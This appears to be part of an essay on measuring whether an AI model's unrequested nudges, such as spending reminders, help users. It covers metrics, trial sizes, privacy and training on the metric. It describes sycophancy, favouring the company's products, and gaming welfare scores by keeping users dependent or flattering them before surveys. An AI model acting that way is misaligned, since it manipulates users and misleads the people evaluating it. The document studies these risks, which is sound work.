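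The UK trial of personal advice shows that advice can be safe and persuasive without making users better off. Luettgau and colleagues worked with clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors to build an automated grader that distinguished safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. After manually reviewing the messages it flagged, they concluded that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Most participants followed the advice, but a few weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies.

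The evidence of effects on users is better for some individual behaviors than for total scores. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a relationship. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models increased attachment without improving psychological or social health. A high score for flattery is therefore a reason to worry. To test a total score in the same way, researchers could randomly assign users to models with different scores and compare how those users are doing some weeks later.

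The existing benchmarks are also of little use for evaluating unrequested nudges, because they grade answers to users' messages. Huang and colleagues' full design code includes a rule against excessive notifications, but they left that rule out of their benchmark because it concerns the whole system and can't be judged from one answer. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the memory and other features of a finished product. A nightly message based on someone's bank records is mostly outside the scope of both benchmarks.

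### Seven metrics for an assistant's nudges

Measuring whether a nudge makes users better off therefore requires evidence from the users themselves. No single measure below is enough, because each misses something and a company could make any one of them look good without helping anyone.

| Metric | What it detects | How to collect it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior change against a holdout group | Whether the nudge causes any change | Withhold the nudge from random users and compare the logs | Count only linked cards, so that a switch to cash looks like saving |
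| WTP after experience, with negative values allowed | The nudge's net value to the user, including annoyance and lost enjoyment | Offer recipients a price list with real money at stake | Survey only active users, or send them inflated savings estimates first |
| Effect by size of mistake | Whether the nudge helps the people who need it | Compare choices that have a known best answer, with and without the advice | Choose only problems that the assistant handles well |
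| Well-being and functioning weeks later | Lasting effects on mood, relationships and the ability to cope alone | Survey both groups, including people who have quit, and set a task without the assistant | Ask just after a pleasant chat, or ask 20 questions and report the best result |
| Opt-outs and reversals | Dislike and regret | Log who mutes the nudge, raises a budget cap or buys the item after all | Hide the off switch |
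| Effects on other people | Costs and benefits that fall on someone else | Survey partners and friends who agree to take part | Let users pick only the contacts who will answer kindly |
| Favoring the provider | Advice that earns the company money at the user's expense | Make the same request with and without a commercial interest at stake | Stop praising the partner's product but leave out what is better about its rivals |

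Reversals are more informative than opt-outs because inertia keeps opt-outs low, as it did for the New York energy reports. Someone who accepts a $450 dining cap and raises it to $600 ten days later has made an effort to undo the advice. People change budgets for other reasons too, so the company should give the holdout group the same budgeting tool without the nudge and compare how often each group raises its caps.

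Messages can also affect people in the holdout group, which biases the comparison. Suppose two friends who usually eat out together both use the assistant, but only one gets the messages. If that friend cancels dinner, both save $40, and the messages seem to have had no effect. Randomly assigning whole households or groups of friends avoids most of this problem, but the company has to know who eats with whom.

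Advice that earns the company money isn't necessarily bad for the user. A credit card that pays the company a $100 commission may still be the best card for a particular user. The test is whether the assistant would have recommended the card without the commission.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company sends a nightly spending reminder to a random half of its users and nothing to the rest. Half of all users eat out too much, paying $40 for a typical restaurant dinner that is worth only $25 to them. The other half are already careful and go out only for dinners worth $50 to them. The careful users are more attentive to the reminder, like the health-conscious people who read the warning label.

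| Per user each month | Overspenders | Careful users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinners given up | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Money saved | $40 | $120 | $80 |
| Value of the dinners given up | −$25 | −$150 | −$87.50 |
| Annoyance and guilt | −$1 | −$3 | −$2 |
| Net effect on the user | +$14 | −$33 | −$9.50 |

The reminder passes the usual tests. Users who receive it spend $80 less a month than the holdout group, and 85% of those who rate it click thumbs-up. But they are rating a polite, accurate message, and many people who dislike it have muted it and so don't rate it.

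The reminder leaves the average user $9.50 a month worse off, but even an analyst who accounts for lost enjoyment and annoyance could conclude that it leaves them $3 better off by relying on averages. The average user saves $80 and skips two dinners, and the average dinner is worth $37.50, so the analyst subtracts $75 for lost enjoyment and $2 for annoyance. This underestimates the loss by $12.50, because three-quarters of the dinners were skipped by people who were right to want them. The analyst can find the error only by checking which users skipped which dinners.

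A price list would show that the reminder makes users worse off on average if it allowed negative answers. Suppose that all users know how the reminder affects them, and that there are equal numbers of overspenders and careful users. The overspenders would pay $14 a month to keep it and the careful users would pay $33 a month to stop it, for an average of −$9.50. If the lowest possible answer were zero, the average would be $7, and the company would expand the program.

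But the overspenders may not know that the reminder helps them. If they still think a $25 dinner is worth $42, they will believe they gave up $42 of enjoyment to save $40, and would pay $3 to get rid of the reminder. The average would then be −$18. An evaluation therefore needs to measure people's mistakes separately, as well as their willingness to pay.

Sending the reminder only to the overspenders, who gain $14 each, would fix this. A company that used its logs to target the users who respond most would instead send it only to the people who lose $33.

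### How many people an evaluation needs

Four weeks off Facebook raised well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations, and two weeks off AI reduced loneliness by 0.10. A single nudge probably does less than that, so an evaluation should be able to detect an effect of 0.10 at the very least. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations and r is the correlation between each person's score before the trial and their score at the end. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real.

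| Effect to detect | People per group, no baseline measure | People per group, baseline correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 standard deviations | 175 | 90 |
| 0.10 standard deviations | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | 3,200 |
| A difference of 0.10 between the effects on two halves of the users | 6,280 | 3,200 |

Asking people how they are before the trial starts nearly halves the number of participants needed, because it removes much of the variation that comes from some people always being more cheerful than others. Targeting requires knowing whether a nudge affects overspenders and careful users differently, and the last row shows that finding this out takes four times as many people as finding an average effect of the same size.

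These figures count people who answer the final survey. In the UK trial about 95% of participants did, so 1,570 answers would have required about 1,650 people per group. Only 28% answered Anthropic's follow-up survey of Claude users, and at that rate the company would need about 5,600 people per group. Starting with more people doesn't fix the bias that arises if the people the nudge annoyed are the ones who stop answering.

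The price list can need fewer people, since everyone who answers has already received the nudge and the evaluation tests whether the average value they place on it is above zero. In the invented example, if valuations had a standard deviation of $40, about 140 people would be enough to distinguish an average of −$9.50 from zero.

None of this is expensive for a company with millions of users. Paying $20 each to the 3,140 people in a two-group trial would cost about $63,000.

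### Before release, after release, and privacy

A company can measure only some of these metrics before launching a product. It can test for favoritism toward a sponsor in an afternoon by sending the model thousands of paired requests. It can also measure the effect on people's mistakes by running the phone-plan experiment with a few hundred volunteers. Benchmarks are also useful at this stage for catching obvious faults such as flattery.

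The other metrics can be measured only after people have lived with the nudge for a while. A sensible compromise is to launch the feature for a small random group, wait two or three months, and run the price list and the well-being survey before giving it to everyone else. Even after the wider launch, the company should keep a holdout group, because the early users may be unusual and the model will change. It can't repeat the trial for every update, but it can rerun the quick tests each time and start a new trial when their results change by more than they do between two runs on the same model.

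All of this requires collecting sensitive information. To judge the spending reminder, an evaluator would want a user's bank records, their answers to questions about loneliness and guilt, and perhaps a survey of their partner. Measuring individual mistakes is the most delicate part. To send help to the right people, the company needs a list of users who misjudge what things are worth, and an advertiser could use the same list to exploit them.

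The company needs detailed information about a sample of only a few thousand users, which partly solves the privacy problem. It could pay volunteers, have an outside research group hold their survey answers, and receive only averages for groups large enough to hide any individual. The team that designs the messages would never see who is lonely. However, volunteers differ from other users, and people who guard their privacy may also be the ones who most dislike a nightly message about their spending. The company can estimate the size of this problem by comparing volunteers with other users on things it already records, such as how often they mute the reminder.

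### Training on the metric

Once a company has a measure of welfare, it will be tempted to train its models to raise the score, and researchers disagree about whether companies should do this. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on criteria such as autonomy and dependence in training. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their scores should not be optimization targets.

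The worry is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. A model trained to maximize its score for clarifying questions would ask one every time, even when an experienced user just wanted a quick answer. One trained to leave important decisions to the user might refuse to say which phone plan is cheaper. There is already evidence of this problem in *PRISM-X*, where tuning models on users' ratings made them more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend.

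Measures taken from real people are harder to game, but it is still possible. A model could raise users' willingness to pay for it by never teaching them to budget, so that they would struggle without it. It could raise their scores on a well-being survey by praising them the day before. Training a model on users' later approval also gives it an incentive to change what they want, a problem Carroll and colleagues found with most simple objectives.

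Keeping part of the test secret helps guard against one kind of gaming, memorizing the public part. Huang and colleagues published their 969 opening messages in May 2026 but withheld a set of 229 longer conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, did best on both sets, though they broke rules more often on the secret one (in 20.1% and 24.0% of checks). So their improvement doesn't seem to come from memorization. A secret test still can't show whether following the rules benefits users.

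Training against specific faults that experiments have linked to harm, such as sycophancy, seems reasonable as long as the company judges the result by a different measure. The price list and the delayed survey are the best candidates to keep out of training because they come closest to measuring what the company wants to know and would take the longest to replace if they stopped working.

Choosing between finished models is also a mild form of training. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of a reminder on 1,570 users each, and none has any effect. By chance alone, the best of the 20 will appear to raise well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations, half the effect the trial was designed to find. The company should test the best version again on new users before reporting that it works.
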